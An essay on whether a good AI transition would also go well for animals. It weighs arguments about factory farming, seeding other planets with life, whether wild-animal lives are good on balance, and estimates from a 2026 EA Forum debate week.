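People accept this conclusion for different reasons, and those reasons matter once the farms change. The *welfare ground* is that the animals' suffering outweighs the good in the rest of the future, or cancels much of it. Bentham's Bulldog claims that a few years of factory farming cause more suffering than all of human history, and that people kill more animals in a year than the number of humans who have ever lived. The claim about killing is true only if farmed fish are included, because people slaughtered 88 billion land animals in 2024 and his own arithmetic implies that about 110 billion people have ever lived. He gives no calculation for the claim about suffering, which depends on how much a chicken's pain counts compared with a person's.

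Even if that weight is small, the total could still be enormous. Williams supposes that pigs are a hundredth as conscious as humans and that killing is wrong in proportion to the victim's consciousness. Slaughtering the hundred million pigs killed each year in the United States would then be as bad as killing a million people, which is his benchmark for a catastrophe. Killing the world's broilers would meet that benchmark even if killing one were a seventy-thousandth as bad as killing a person. Williams's example concerns killing, but the same multiplication applies to suffering.

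The welfare ground does not rule out all animal farming. Harris lists "genuinely high-welfare animal products" among the things AI might bring. If abundance gave every farmed animal space, health, company and a painless death, and their lives were good on balance, the suffering that condemned factory farming would be gone and this future would pass on the welfare ground. Some advocates would find that hard to accept, but they should concede it if suffering was their only complaint. They could still object that killing a healthy young animal deprives it of years it would have enjoyed, which is a reason to let farmed animals live longer and perhaps to farm fewer of them. They could also doubt that farmers would spend the gains from AI on the animals. Neither reply shows that good farms are impossible, so the argument applies only to factory farming, which is all its premises cover.

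On the *rights ground*, the same good farms would fail, because using a sentient being as a means is wrong however well it lives. Williams points to Tom Regan's *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), which gives rights to any "experiencing subject of a life". If a single threshold of this kind determines who has rights, a pig above it has the same right to life as a person. Ramillon applies a similar thought to lock-in, arguing that people already think of animals as means and not as ends in themselves, and that the factory farm applies technology to that idea. A future with gentler farms could therefore lock in the attitude that rights theorists object to. The rights ground also has a gap, since a threshold that includes pigs may still exclude shrimps or insects, the most numerous farmed animals.

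On the *evidence ground*, factory farming is a warning, because a society that does this to chickens when it has no need to would probably mistreat other weak minds, including digital ones if any turn out to be sentient. Anthis thinks that powerful beings in the far future will probably use large numbers of weaker sentient beings for labour, experiments, entertainment or threats against rivals, because the powerful have always used the weak. He fears that suffering could be useful to them, since punishment might motivate a sentient workforce better than reward. He is not particularly worried that farms for biological animals will last, because they are such an inefficient way to make food, but he does worry about something similar and more efficient.

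So cheap cultivated meat could satisfy the welfare and rights grounds but offer little reassurance on the evidence ground. If people stopped farming chickens only because something else was cheaper, that would show nothing about how they would treat a mind that was profitable to exploit. Farms that treated animals well would be more reassuring in one respect, since they would show people paying for the welfare of animals that could not demand it.

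Anthis calls his views mostly intuitions, and how people treat chickens is an uncertain guide to how they would treat other minds. People who eat factory-farmed chicken often take excellent care of their dogs. A digital mind that could talk and plead might get the sympathy that dogs get. Anthis's example, a sentient program that mines asteroids and has no face, might get less sympathy than a chicken does. Factory farming shows that wealthy people can tolerate enormous suffering when they rarely see it and benefit from the products. It is weaker evidence about how they would treat a mind that worked beside them and complained.

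### The comparison with slavery

Bentham's Bulldog uses the abolition of slavery, as William MacAskill recounts it in *What We Owe the Future*, to answer people who expect factory farming to fade away. Slavery was highly profitable and growing when Britain abolished it. The government spent about 40% of its annual budget on paying off slave owners, and then worked to get other European countries to abolish slavery too. Economic interest is a poor explanation for this. On MacAskill's account, abolition depended largely on activists who made persuasive moral appeals, and it might not have happened without them. If so, people may continue a profitable wrong until someone persuades them to stop.

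Slavery was abolished even though it was profitable, but this history cannot show that it would have lasted without the activists, because we cannot observe what would have happened otherwise. A review in *The Philosopher* objects that episodes like this one give MacAskill's readers the sense that future events are as easy to understand as past ones. *What We Owe the Past*, an essay in the journal *Logos*, uses his account of British abolition as an example of the view of history it criticizes.

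Even if MacAskill is right about Britain, ending factory farming may be harder than ending slavery in one respect and easier in another. Enslaved people revolted, as tens of thousands did in Jamaica in 1831, and some who got free wrote books and gave lectures that changed minds. Chickens can do none of this, so their cause depends entirely on the concern of others. But cultivated meat might let people keep the food they like, whereas no invention offered British shoppers the same sugar at the same price without slave labour. If shoppers accept the substitute, factory farming could end without the moral victory that abolition required.

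Animal advocates may also have less time than abolitionists did. British campaigners founded their first national abolition society in 1787, and Parliament passed the Slavery Abolition Act 46 years later, in 1833. If the AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecast is right, AI will start to transform society in far less time than that. This makes abolition a less reassuring precedent, but only if lock-in follows quickly, which is uncertain.

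The comparison supports the claim that a society can keep a profitable practice it has the means to end, and that moral argument can sometimes end it. Accepting this doesn't require thinking that a chicken matters as much as a person. The comparison also makes it more credible, though not certain, that factory farming could continue after scarcity ends.

### Whether a good future with farms is a failure or only less good

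Slavery also tests the last premise. In 1861 the US Congress passed the Corwin Amendment, which would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery and blocked any later amendment on the matter. The states never ratified it. Williams argues that even supporters of slavery should have opposed it, because they might have been wrong. Suppose the states had ratified the amendment, slavery had lasted, and free Americans had still become as rich as they are today. Most people would now call that country a failure rather than a flawed success, because a permanent and avoidable wrong can spoil an outcome excellent for everyone else.

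A critic can agree and still object to calling a rich, free world with factory farms a "failure". On this view, the word applies only to extinction and tyranny, and a future in which people flourish is only less good than it might have been. The usual definitions of the worst outcomes do not settle the matter in the critic's favour. Ord defines an *unrecoverable dystopia* as a world with civilisation intact but locked into a terrible form, "with little or no value". One definition of existential catastrophe that Greaves considers is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future, and she explicitly includes effects on non-human animals in that value.

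Greaves's examples of catastrophe include a permanent totalitarian regime under which most future people live in very poor conditions. It is a catastrophe because an enormous amount of welfare is lost over a very long time. If farmed animals matter enough, permanent factory farming could involve a loss of the same kind and size, and it would be arbitrary to call only the regime a failure. If they matter very little, the critic is right, and the future with farms is only somewhat less good. The disagreement over whether to call it a failure is therefore mostly about the moral weight of farmed animals. A rights theorist need not judge the outcome by welfare, and Greaves allows that a large enough loss of something else could also count as a catastrophe.

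Treating failure as a threshold has a practical drawback. A government might be able to ban the worst cages but not to close the farms. The ban could spare billions of animals a great deal of pain, but if the future counts as a failure with or without it, the standard gives the government no reason to pass it. Judging failure by degrees is better for choosing between imperfect futures, while a threshold is more useful for deciding what nobody should make permanent. The argument against factory farming is strongest when the question is whether to make it permanent.

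If factory farming still existed in 2050, people then could not be certain whether it would last another ten years or a million. Greaves raises this difficulty for a dictatorship that looks permanent, since under the definition above nobody at the time could be sure that it was a catastrophe. She suggests defining the catastrophe by the loss of *expected value*, which weights the value of each possible future by its probability. Under that definition, a law that made factory farming much harder to abolish would do serious damage as soon as it passed, even if a later generation repealed it.

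## The view that spreading wild animals to other worlds would make it a failure

A society that filled other planets with wild animals would be starting a new practice rather than failing to end an existing one like factory farming, and many of the people involved would think of what they were doing as a gift. They could use *terraforming* (altering another planet so that Earth life can live on it) or *directed panspermia* (deliberately sending microbes or other seeds of life to other planets). Tomasik (2014), in *Will Space Colonization Multiply Wild-Animal Suffering?*, objects to both because predation, disease and early death are endemic wherever natural selection shapes animal life, so a planet that copied Earth's ecosystems would copy their suffering too.

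One such planet would hold more animals than factory farms do, since wild animals far outnumber farmed ones. Tomasik also worries about virtual wildlife. People might simulate Earth's past out of nostalgia, or biologists might simulate evolution to study it, and animals with lifelike digital brains would suffer when eaten. He expects digital minds to dominate the long-run future.

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011), Tomasik estimates a roughly 70% chance that colonising space would cause more suffering than it prevents. The estimate leaves out happiness. On a suffering-focused view, it is nearly enough to conclude that colonisation would be bad. Someone who also counts happiness can accept the estimate and still want people to colonise space, just as a growing human population can suffer more in total and still be worth having.

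### What creators owe their creations

Sending a probe full of microbes to another world does nothing for the wellbeing of the people who launch it. In *Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World-Creation* (2021), the philosopher Gary O'Brien concludes that only values independent of human wellbeing could justify such a mission, and he asks what those values would imply if sentient animals evolved there.

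O'Brien's first argument resembles Tomasik's but goes further into the causes. He argues that suffering on Earth comes from structural features of natural selection, so we can predict that it would prevail on the target planet too. According to *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth*, a 2025 draft that appears to be Jim Buhler's, he means scarcity and antagonism. Animals breed until there is too little for all of them, and many live by eating others.

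O'Brien's second argument comes from the ethics of having children. Parents owe a child care and a reasonable chance of flourishing, not just a life in which pleasure narrowly exceeds pain. People who seed a planet light years away can give neither to the animals that evolve there. This argument does not depend on adding up pleasure and pain. If nearly every animal on the new planet died in infancy, the people who seeded it would have failed in their duty even if the survivors were happy enough to make the total positive.

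The weak point in O'Brien's argument is how remote the act is from the animals. A parent creates a particular child, whereas someone who launches microbes starts a process that might produce animals only after an immense time, or never. We don't usually think that people have parental duties towards whatever evolves from their actions. But O'Brien could reply that the senders foresee sentient animals, and that being unable to look after them is a reason not to create them. Terraforming is a clearer case because settlers would choose and release the animals.

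### The price of waiting

In *To Seed or Not to Seed* (2025), the ethicist Asher Soryl and the futurist Anders Sandberg try to estimate what directed panspermia would be worth. Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar exploration, gives the main inputs. The payload could be a 1 kg container of freeze-dried bacterial spores in sheaths that block ultraviolet light and dissolve in water. One hardy species, when dried and frozen, can survive as much radiation as Earth's natural background delivers in hundreds of millions of years, so the probe can be slow and cheap. Genetic modification might also make evolution on the new planet about a thousand times faster, so if animals would otherwise take 3 billion years to appear, they would take 3 million.

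Delay also has a downside. The accelerating expansion of the universe carries about three galaxies a year beyond our reach, and Soryl and Sandberg calculate that these contain about a billion potentially habitable planets.

Whether a delay in seeding other planets with life is a loss depends on what one values. In *Sowing Seeds in the Cosmos*, Sandberg describes a *biocentrist* as someone who thinks life is valuable in itself, so seeding dead planets is a duty. A *welfarist* cares only about how living beings feel, so a dead planet is better than one with more suffering than happiness. A century's delay would mean a hundred billion fewer planets seeded, which a biocentrist would mourn. A welfarist who expects more suffering than happiness on those planets would count it as a hundred billion disasters avoided. Sandberg writes that he leans towards one view and Soryl towards the other, but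 they agree on a moratorium on developing the technology, at least until people know how to use it without risking suffering on an astronomical scale.

A hundred billion planets lost to caution would be a tiny share of what is available. If probes could reach 10 billion galaxies, losing three a year for a century would mean losing 300, or about one in 33 million. Keeping everyone to the moratorium is a harder problem. Sandberg expects that small countries and wealthy individuals will soon be able to afford such probes, and a launch by a single enthusiast would undo everyone else's restraint.

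If somebody launched seeds of life to other worlds during the AI transition, no animal would suffer from it for millions of years, so people assessing the transition might see nothing wrong. We would have to judge the launch by its expected consequences, as we would a law that makes factory farming harder to abolish.

### Whether wild lives are bad on balance

If most wild lives are good, both Tomasik's worry and the welfarist's become weaker, and the main reason left to hold them is a suffering-focused view. In a 1995 paper, "Towards welfare biology", the economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued formally that most wild lives are not good. He called this conclusion the Buddhist Premise, which Groff (2019), in *How much do wild animals suffer*, describes as the claim that under reasonable conditions suffering should exceed enjoyment for the average wild animal. According to Groff, many writings on wild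 animals cite Ng's paper, or works that cite it, so more people may have absorbed its conclusion than realise it.

In Ng's model, an animal's body uses resources, such as energy, to produce feelings. Enjoyment rewards animals that succeed in reproducing and suffering punishes those that fail, and natural selection favours the widest gap between the two that a fixed amount of resources allows. Each extra unit of resources produces less feeling than the one before. Because failures far outnumber successes, making every failure agonising would take a lot of resources, so each failure hurts less than each success pleases. Ng concluded that total suffering still exceeds total enjoyment because there are so many failures.

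Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, found an error in this model. Once they corrected it, the model no longer showed which of the two predominates. A little algebra shows why. Let *n* be the number of failures for each success, *e* the cost of a success's enjoyment and *s* the cost of a failure's suffering. Let *f* be the function that turns cost into intensity of feeling. Natural selection maximises *f*(*e*) + *f*(*s*) while keeping *e* + *ns* within the budget. Since the species pays for suffering *n* times over, the last unit of cost spent on suffering has to buy *n* times as much feeling as the last unit spent on enjoyment:

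*f*′(*s*) = *n* × *f*′(*e*)

Suppose there are 1,000 failures for each success. The result depends on the shape of *f*:

- If intensity grows with the fourth root of cost, total suffering is 100 times total enjoyment.
- If it grows with the square root, the two are exactly equal.
- If it grows with cost to the power of three quarters, total enjoyment is a million times total suffering.

All three functions have diminishing returns, so diminishing returns alone cannot establish Ng's conclusion. The conclusion also depends on how fast the returns diminish, which nobody has measured.

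Groff and Ng's illustration uses a logarithm for *f*. For a species with very many failures, the balance between suffering and enjoyment then depends on the individual's budget multiplied by a number for how readily cost produces feeling. With half a million failures for each success, failures do not suffer at all if this product is 0.9, but total suffering is about 15,000 times total enjoyment if it is 2. This fits their remark that the balance may lean further towards suffering in species with more intense experiences. It also means we can learn little from the model until someone measures its inputs. Groff warns that the models in both papers are probably deeply flawed, and says the correction does not show that enjoyment predominates.

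Lukas Gloor (2026) has since warned against overcorrecting. In *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments*, he disputes what he calls the Evening Out Argument, which holds that evolution would dull any suffering that an animal can hardly avoid, because pain that cannot change behaviour is a disadvantage with no benefit. He thinks this logic fails for large categories of animal experience. He would rather remain uncertain, or study the lives of representative animals, than trust such models in either direction.

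Buhler is less sure that observation would do better than theory. He argues that natural selection directly favours suffering, because punishment is often more effective than reward at changing behaviour. An animal that fears injury avoids it. Missing a reward also brings frustration, while avoiding a punishment brings no comparable pleasure. This is a good reason to expect that animals on a seeded planet would be able to suffer, but a weaker reason to expect suffering to predominate, because a very effective punishment may keep an animal out of danger and so rarely be needed.

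### One fish and a million eggs

The philosopher Oscar Horta argues that in species with huge numbers of young, most of which die early, a painful death takes up much of a very short life and leaves little time for anything good to make up for it. His argument does not need a model of how evolution allocates resources. Browning and Veit (2023), in *Positive Wild Animal Welfare*, treat it as one of three main lines of evidence that suffering predominates, along with the horror of wild deaths and the hardship of wild lives. They dispute all three.

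Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fish lays a million eggs, of which two grow into breeding adults and 999,998 die young. Each adult lives for 2,000 days that are good on balance, for a total of 4,000. The brood's total welfare then depends on how many of the young can feel anything before they die and how bad each death is. The table shows how bad a death would have to be to cancel the adults' 4,000 good days.

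| Young that become sentient before they die | Each death would have to cancel |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 good days |
| 10,000 | about 10 hours of a good day |
| 100,000 | about 1 hour |
| All 999,998 | about 6 minutes |

Biologists have not settled when a young fish begins to feel, and the balance of happiness and suffering in a brood depends on the answer. If sentience begins late, when all but a thousand or so of the young have already died, the brood probably experiences more happiness than suffering, but if it begins in the egg, even a mildly unpleasant death is enough to make the brood's suffering outweigh its happiness.

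How bad a quick death is depends on how long it lasts and how intense it is. In the row with 100,000 sentient young, if each death takes fifteen minutes, the deaths outweigh the adults' 4,000 good days when dying is about four times as bad, minute for minute, as an ordinary good day is good. If each death takes ten seconds, dying has to be about 350 times as bad. Some people would find that ratio absurd, and others would say that ten seconds of being eaten alive easily reaches it. On the strictest suffering-focused views, no number of good days makes up for the worst agony, so the adults' 4,000 days cannot offset even one such death.

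Browning and Veit think people overestimate how much dying animals suffer. Predators usually kill quickly, because prey that stays alive might escape. The explorer David Livingstone recalled feeling dreamy when a lion seized him, and noticed his injuries only afterwards. In experiments, rats that had encountered a cat became less sensitive to pain, and a drug that blocks the body's natural opioids reversed the effect. Browning and Veit think this makes evolutionary sense, because pain helps an animal rest and recover but hinders its escape. They concede that hyenas and African wild dogs eat some of their prey alive, and that deaths from hunger or disease can last for weeks.

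The rat experiments are good evidence that fear can dull pain in a mammal, but they do not show that a fish larva has the same defence, or that it would help a larva that starves. Browning and Veit also argue that even a terrible quarter of an hour while dying counts for little against a whole lifetime. As they partly acknowledge, this argument works best for large, long-lived animals. It is weaker for the million young, because most of them die so early that they have almost no life to weigh against a painful death.

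What the young feel before they die could matter more than their deaths. If each of the 100,000 sentient young had one good day first, its death would have to be bad enough to cancel a day and an hour of good life before the brood's suffering outweighed its happiness. If each instead had one day of hunger as bad as a good day is good, the brood's suffering would far outweigh its happiness, however gentle the deaths were. Browning and Veit offer reasons to be hopeful about ordinary days. Chronic stress harms an animal's immune system, so they doubt that prey live in constant fear, even though many species change where they feed when predators are near. Bad feelings also often lead to good ones, as when hunger drives an animal to search for food and then gives way to the pleasure of eating, but most of the million young never find much food.

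None of this shows that wild lives are good. Browning and Veit say that without measurements, the debate rests only on intuitions, which can go either way. The premise that wild lives are bad on balance is therefore plausible but unproven. It looks strongest for species like fish, which account for most animals ever born.

### Not creating what nobody can assess

Mal Graham, the strategy director of Wild Animal Initiative, thinks spreading animals to other planets would be extremely bad, but she does not rely on that premise. Speaking for herself and not for the organisation, she says she is clueless about how good a typical wild life is and would not press a button that wiped out all wild animals. She objects because nobody knows how to ensure that animals on another planet would live good lives. Even if wild animals on Earth were known to be doing very well, those on another planet might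 not be, depending on which species people took and what they tried before they succeeded. She compares this with thinking that most pet dogs have great lives but still not wanting someone with no experience to buy one.

A critic asked Graham whether the same reasoning would rule out sending humans, since nobody can prove that the average human life is good either. She replied that people would go by choice, and that we understand human welfare far better than animal welfare. The first reason does not apply to the settlers' children, but the second does.

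The argument gets much of its force from irreversibility. Buhler points out in a draft that a society that holds back can still seed a planet later, but probably can't undo the seeding once it has happened. A new biosphere might last as long as Earth's or longer, particularly if its designers made it resilient to improve the project's chances. A simple calculation shows the value of waiting. Suppose that seeding has a value of +1 if wild lives are good and −1 if they are bad, and that research will eventually reveal which. Someone who thinks the two equally likely expects 0 from seeding now. If she waits and seeds only if research shows that wild lives are good, she expects about 0.5. Even if she is 90% sure that they are good, she expects 0.8 from seeding now and 0.9 from waiting.

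Waiting is less attractive if the opportunity to seed other worlds might disappear in the meantime. Over a century, the expansion of the universe puts too little out of reach to matter, but human extinction would end the opportunity entirely. *A longtermist case for directed panspermia* argues for seeding as a "biotic hedge", or insurance against the end of all life on Earth. If there is a one in ten chance that humanity disappears before it can act, waiting is worth 0.81 to someone who is 90% sure that wild lives are good, barely more than seeding now. Anyone more than about 91% sure should seed at once. The hedge is therefore a serious argument for an optimist about wild lives. It doesn't help someone who is unsure whether they are good, because replacing life on Earth is worthwhile only if that life is worth having.

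Tomasik doubts the value of keeping options open for a different reason. Keeping them open assumes that later generations will choose well, and he expects that most people would rather promote life than hold back, whatever the evidence about suffering. That makes waiting less valuable, but it doesn't make seeding now any better, because a later society that ignored the evidence and seeded other worlds would produce much the same result.

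Eckerström Liedholm notes that the number of animals on Earth can fall only to zero, while the number that could live on seeded planets has no such limit. This asymmetry matters especially to people who are averse to risk or who give priority to suffering. For them, an even chance of a thousand planets of happy animals does not make up for an even chance of a thousand planets of miserable ones.

### The case for spreading life

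Some people regard seeding other planets as a duty. Tomasik reports that in 2009 the chemist Michael Mautner proposed a "panbiotic ethics" whose goal is to spread life through the galaxy and maximise its total mass over time, measured in kilogram-years. Mautner argues that all organisms strive to survive and reproduce, and that this answers the question of life's purpose. Tomasik replies that this confuses two senses of "purpose", because the biological fact that living things collectively tend to do something doesn't mean that anyone should aim for it. The physicist Claudius Gros gives a simpler reason for his own seeding proposal, the Genesis Project. He thinks life is beautiful and deserves a chance to flourish.

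This conflict is partly avoidable. A forest of moss and bacteria contains a lot of life when measured in kilogram-years, but nothing in it suffers. Biocentrists and welfarists could in principle agree on planets with plenty of life and no sentient animals, although Mautner adds that we may wish to maximise conscious life. It would be difficult to keep animals from evolving over billions of years with no one there to intervene. Buhler's draft mentions a call for research into spreading life with little or no suffering, but says nobody has argued that such research is likely to happen, let alone succeed.

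Others value species and ecosystems as wholes. The philosopher Oskari Sivula has sketched this position without defending it. On this view, a galaxy with life in it is better than an empty one even if it contains more suffering than happiness, so long as the existence of life has a very high value of its own. Sivula has also warned that it could be reckless to create vast amounts of suffering, a known evil, for the sake of something only plausibly good. In a draft paper, Buhler objects that it is presumptuous and uncompassionate to decide on an animal's behalf that it should exist for reasons unrelated to how its life feels. That is a fair objection to anyone who claims that seeding would benefit the animals. But a person who values ecosystems can admit that the animals would suffer and still think the result is worth it, as many conservationists implicitly do on Earth. The disagreement is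 then over how much suffering a beautiful and complex living world can justify, which studies of animal welfare cannot settle.

Another objection is that if wild nature is too cruel to copy, consistency may require us to destroy it here as well, which most people would find monstrous. Buhler's draft calls this the "logger argument" and answers that one can think it wrong to conceive a child and abandon it without thinking that anyone should kill orphans. Wild animals that already exist mostly try to stay alive, and killing them would harm them, while animals that nobody has created have no such interest. The same distinction answers a challenge from a writer at Centauri Dreams, who observes that life always involves suffering and that we would still deflect an asteroid to save our own. Deflecting the asteroid would protect those who already exist.

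The most hopeful argument for going into space is that settlers might relieve suffering there. The philosopher David Pearce has imagined "cosmic rescue missions" to planets where animals evolved independently. If such planets are common, a civilisation that stays on Earth leaves their animals to predators and disease. In the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Tomasik calls rescue a nice idea but doubts that it would outweigh the harm of going into space. Nobody has yet found life elsewhere, and most of what exists may be bacteria. Environmentalists would probably want to leave alien habitats alone. Spreading suffering would also be easier than relieving it, because more planets could probably support life than already have it, and sending out capsules of microbes takes less work than redesigning an ecosystem.

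Tomasik allows that if aliens would eventually colonise this part of the universe anyway, humans might do it more kindly. Suppose colonisation by humans with humane values would cause half as much suffering as colonisation by aliens. It would then reduce expected suffering if the chance that aliens would otherwise come was above 50%. If there is also an even chance that people with those values lose control of the process, for instance to a rogue AI no kinder than the aliens, the threshold rises to 75%. Tomasik finds it hard to be that confident that aliens would come when nobody has detected any.

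Pearce's proposal still matters for a success criterion because it separates settling space from spreading wild animals there. A civilisation could settle other planets, bring no animals to the lifeless ones and help any animals it found. People who object to spreading wild-animal suffering would not have to call that a failure.

### Evidence that could settle the welfare question

Scientists know very little about how wild animals feel. Wild Animal Initiative's *Ensuring positive outcomes when managing wildlife for welfare* (2026) describes the organisation as still developing baseline knowledge of what wild animals' lives are like. Browning and Veit (2021), in *Extending animal welfare science to include wild animals*, concluded that Ng's models had problems but that his call for a science of wild animal welfare was sound. They think this science can develop from methods already used for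 captive animals.

For the fish with a million eggs, it would be most useful to know the age at which the young become sentient. Researchers could test whether a painkiller changes how much food or safety larvae of different ages will give up to avoid a harmful stimulus, since making that trade-off takes more than reflex. If these signs appeared only after 99.9% of the brood had normally died, the brood would belong in the first row of the table, and each death would have to cancel four good days. If they appeared in newly hatched fish, the brood would belong near the bottom. No single experiment could prove that a larva feels pain, but consistent results across several species would change the estimate substantially.

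Field biologists would also need to record when and how the young die. Survival counts alone do not distinguish starving over two days from dying within ten seconds in another fish's mouth, and the calculation should treat these deaths very differently. Experiments like the one with rats and cats could test whether fish and insects also have a way of dulling pain when a predator catches them.

Ordinary days are harder to study. Browning and Veit warn that a stress response does not show that an animal feels bad, because prey that avoid a dangerous meadow may be cautious rather than afraid. Researchers would first have to find physical or behavioural signs that reliably indicate feelings, probably in captive animals whose circumstances they control, and then look for those signs in free-living animals of different ages. They would also have to choose species by how numerous they are, because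 studying deer and songbirds would teach them little about an ecosystem in which nearly all the animals are mites, insects and young fish.

Good data of this kind could show that most sentient wild animals spend their lives mostly content or mostly hungry, and either result would change many people's views. But it could not establish how many contented days make up for one agonising death, so someone with a suffering-focused view might see the same figures as an optimist and still oppose seeding. Data from Earth would also be an uncertain guide to a planet with different gravity, seasons and food, so seeding it would be an experiment on the first generations of animals.

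## The views that no separate test for animals is needed, or that none can be applied

Someone can care a great deal about chickens and wild fish and still see no use for a separate test of how they fare. Optimists think an AI transition that goes well for people would go well for animals too, so it is enough to check how people fare. Sceptics think nobody can tell whether a given transition would help or harm animals, so nobody could apply the test. The two views conflict, because the optimists make the kind of forecast that the sceptics think is impossible.

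### Reasons to expect animals to share in people's success

According to Lewis Bollard of Open Philanthropy, optimists hope that after AGI, vast wealth will make the cruel cost-cutting of factory farms pointless, new proteins will outcompete meat, and rational AIs will inspire people to extend to all animals the concern they already feel for some.

Michael Dickens, who writes about AI and animal welfare, makes the strongest claim about technology. In March 2026 he argued that no plausible world has both transformative AI and factory farms. He expects that either AI progress will slow, because it hits a technical wall or people decide to stop it, or superintelligent AI will change almost everything. He thinks many animal advocates imagine something in between, where AI invents cheap cultivated meat and the farm lobby then keeps it off the shelves. In his view, they are treating AI as if it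 would only speed up research. AI that can do any intellectual work would also replace campaigners, lobbyists and regulators, and he sees no obvious way for the politics of 2026 to still apply in such a world.

To convey the speed, Dickens borrows a comparison from the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo imagines someone who lives in England from 1520 to 2020 but experiences time a hundred times more slowly than everyone else, so five centuries feel like five years. Little changes in the first year, but the railway, the telegraph, Darwin, the aeroplane and the First World War arrive in the fourth.

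The comparison is a good reason not to assume that today's farm politics will continue, but it doesn't support expecting farms to disappear, because the factory farm itself arrived in the fifth year. Rapid change can end an old cruelty or industrialise it. There are also possible futures between Dickens's two. *Reflections on AI Safety vs. AI x Animals without a clear conclusion* describes worlds in which AI remains a useful tool and life is "kind of alright" for people. AI safety researchers have little reason to study such worlds, since nothing terrible happens to anyone they are trying to protect, but the same tools could make factory farms more efficient at the animals' expense.

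Even if Dickens is right about farms, their disappearance would not help wild animals, and he does not claim that it would. In *I used to think aligned ASI would be good for all sentient beings* (2026), he puts the chance that an aligned artificial superintelligence (ASI) would be good for animals at 70%.

One participant in Tremlett's debate argued instead that abundance would help animals. On this view, once intelligence costs almost nothing, today's trade-offs will disappear and outcomes will depend mainly on what people ultimately value. More people value animals' welfare than value their suffering, so animals should gain. *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* is pessimistic about cultivated meat but accepts part of this argument. It argues that farms treat animals badly mainly because treating them well costs money, and that this cost will shrink relative to people's wealth.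 People's morals would not have to improve, since many people already care a little about animals.

Suppose, for illustration, that decent conditions for farmed animals add $200 a year to a household's food bill. That is 0.4% of a $50,000 income but only 0.004% of a $5 million income. A family that cares too little to pay now might pay without noticing if it were that rich. This holds only if the extra cost stays the same as incomes grow. If people a hundred times richer keep a hundred times as many animals, decent conditions will again cost 0.4% of their income. Helping wild animals might never become cheap relative to income, because the cost grows with the amount of nature there is to look after.

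Abundance would also make ordinary meat cheap, so price would no longer deter shoppers. And a farm that saves a hundredth of a cent per bird by crowding still gains if its customers can't see the difference. *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* leaves open whether this competition to cut costs would continue once decent treatment cost almost nothing. It concedes that people already pass up many improvements that cost very little. That is the best evidence available on the question, and it suggests that low costs lead to improvements only when somebody demands them.

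The most ambitious hope is that people, or the AIs they consult, will become wiser. Erich Grunewald expects AI aligned with human values to give good moral advice and help improve those values. The essay *Does focusing on animal welfare make sense if you're AI-pilled?* (slang for convinced that AI will soon transform the world) argues that people like meat rather than factory farms, and invent justifications for how they get it. Once they can have meat without the suffering, it argues, they will have no reason to let the suffering continue. The essay adds that AI safety researchers already take animals seriously, and its author cannot think of a veteran of the field who would not.

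A commenter gave the example of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed coherent extrapolated volition and is highly confident that animals have no moral standing. Another commenter explained that, in Yudkowsky's view, experience requires a self, and a self requires a brain that can represent itself, which rules out most animals and perhaps human babies under about 18 months. The essay's author disagrees with Yudkowsky but thinks he has considered the matter far more carefully than most people. If so, careful reflection does not reliably lead to concern for chickens. Most people who think about consciousness reject Yudkowsky's theory, and he may be wrong, but a wise AI that adopted it would see nothing to regret in how broiler chickens are farmed.

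Elif Özdemir made a related point in Tremlett's debate. People who worry about AI do not assume that a more intelligent system will automatically treat humans well. If they did, they would build it as fast as possible. Özdemir asks them to be equally cautious about what a more capable humanity will do to animals. Optimists can reply that most people feel some sympathy for animals, while a misaligned AI might feel none for people, but this is only a partial answer because factory farming has persisted for decades despite that sympathy.

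Some optimists avoid the problem by how they define success for humans. One participant read "goes well for humans" as covering human values after further refinement, and another thought the outcomes for humans and animals coincide if "goes well" includes continued moral progress. On these readings, the claim that a good outcome for humans is also good for animals is close to a tautology. The test for animals is still needed, but it becomes part of the test for humans, so a rich society that never improved its treatment of animals would fail both.

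### The debate week of March 2026

From 23 to 29 March 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum held a debate week on whether a good outcome for people would also be good for animals. In Tremlett's *Announcing: AGI & Animals Debate Week* (2026), the proposed statement was that AGI would "probably" go well for animals, with "probably" defined as a 70% chance. A reader pointed out that this made no sense on a sliding scale, because someone who put the chance at 60% would have to answer no and someone at 80% yes. Tremlett dropped "probably", and the final statement, in EA Forum's *AGI & Animals Debate Week* (2026), was "If AGI goes well for humans, it'll go well for animals."

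Steven Rouk, who commented on the final vote, saw a slight majority on the "disagree" side. Votes clustered around "mostly disagree" and "slightly agree", with a large gap around "mostly agree". Anyone who logged in to the forum could vote, and its users are unusually interested in both AI and animals. For the first few hours, the slider had no labels showing which end meant "agree".

The voters also did not all measure the same thing. Jim Buhler voted 0%, meaning that nobody should believe AGI would go well for animals, but that nobody should believe the opposite either. Dickens, who was still using the original wording, thought a good outcome was 70% likely and wondered whether that put him exactly in the middle. The vote shows little more than that people who had thought about the question were divided.

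The essays written for the week are more informative because several give a number and the reasons for it. Dickens bases his 70% figure on three ways people could end up with superintelligence that does what it should.

| How people avoid disaster | Probability | Chance that animals do well |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes much longer to arrive than expected | 15% | 80% |
| People decide together not to build superintelligence yet | 15% | 80% |
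| Today's alignment methods turn out to work | 15% | 50% |

The remaining 55% covers futures in which misaligned AI kills everyone (40%) and those in which his whole way of thinking is mistaken (15%). In the first two rows, people have time for what he calls a deep solution, such as working out what humanity would want on reflection, and he thinks it would probably include animals. The 50% in the last row mostly reflects ignorance. Weighting the chance in each row by that row's probability gives (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.5) ÷ 0.45, or 70%.

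Much of the optimism in this figure comes from delay. If AI arrives soon, the first row disappears and the same calculation gives 65%. If people don't pause either, only the last row is left and the figure is 50%.

Eckerström Liedholm's 30% and Dickens's 70% are estimates of slightly different things. Dickens asked what happens if people build an aligned superintelligence. Eckerström Liedholm's low bar for humans also includes mediocre worlds where little has changed and factory farms are still open, while his bar for animals is much higher. But some of the gap reflects a real difference in outlook. Eckerström Liedholm thinks that if AGI goes well for people, it will most likely be because it adopts roughly the values of an average person today, and those values permit factory farming.

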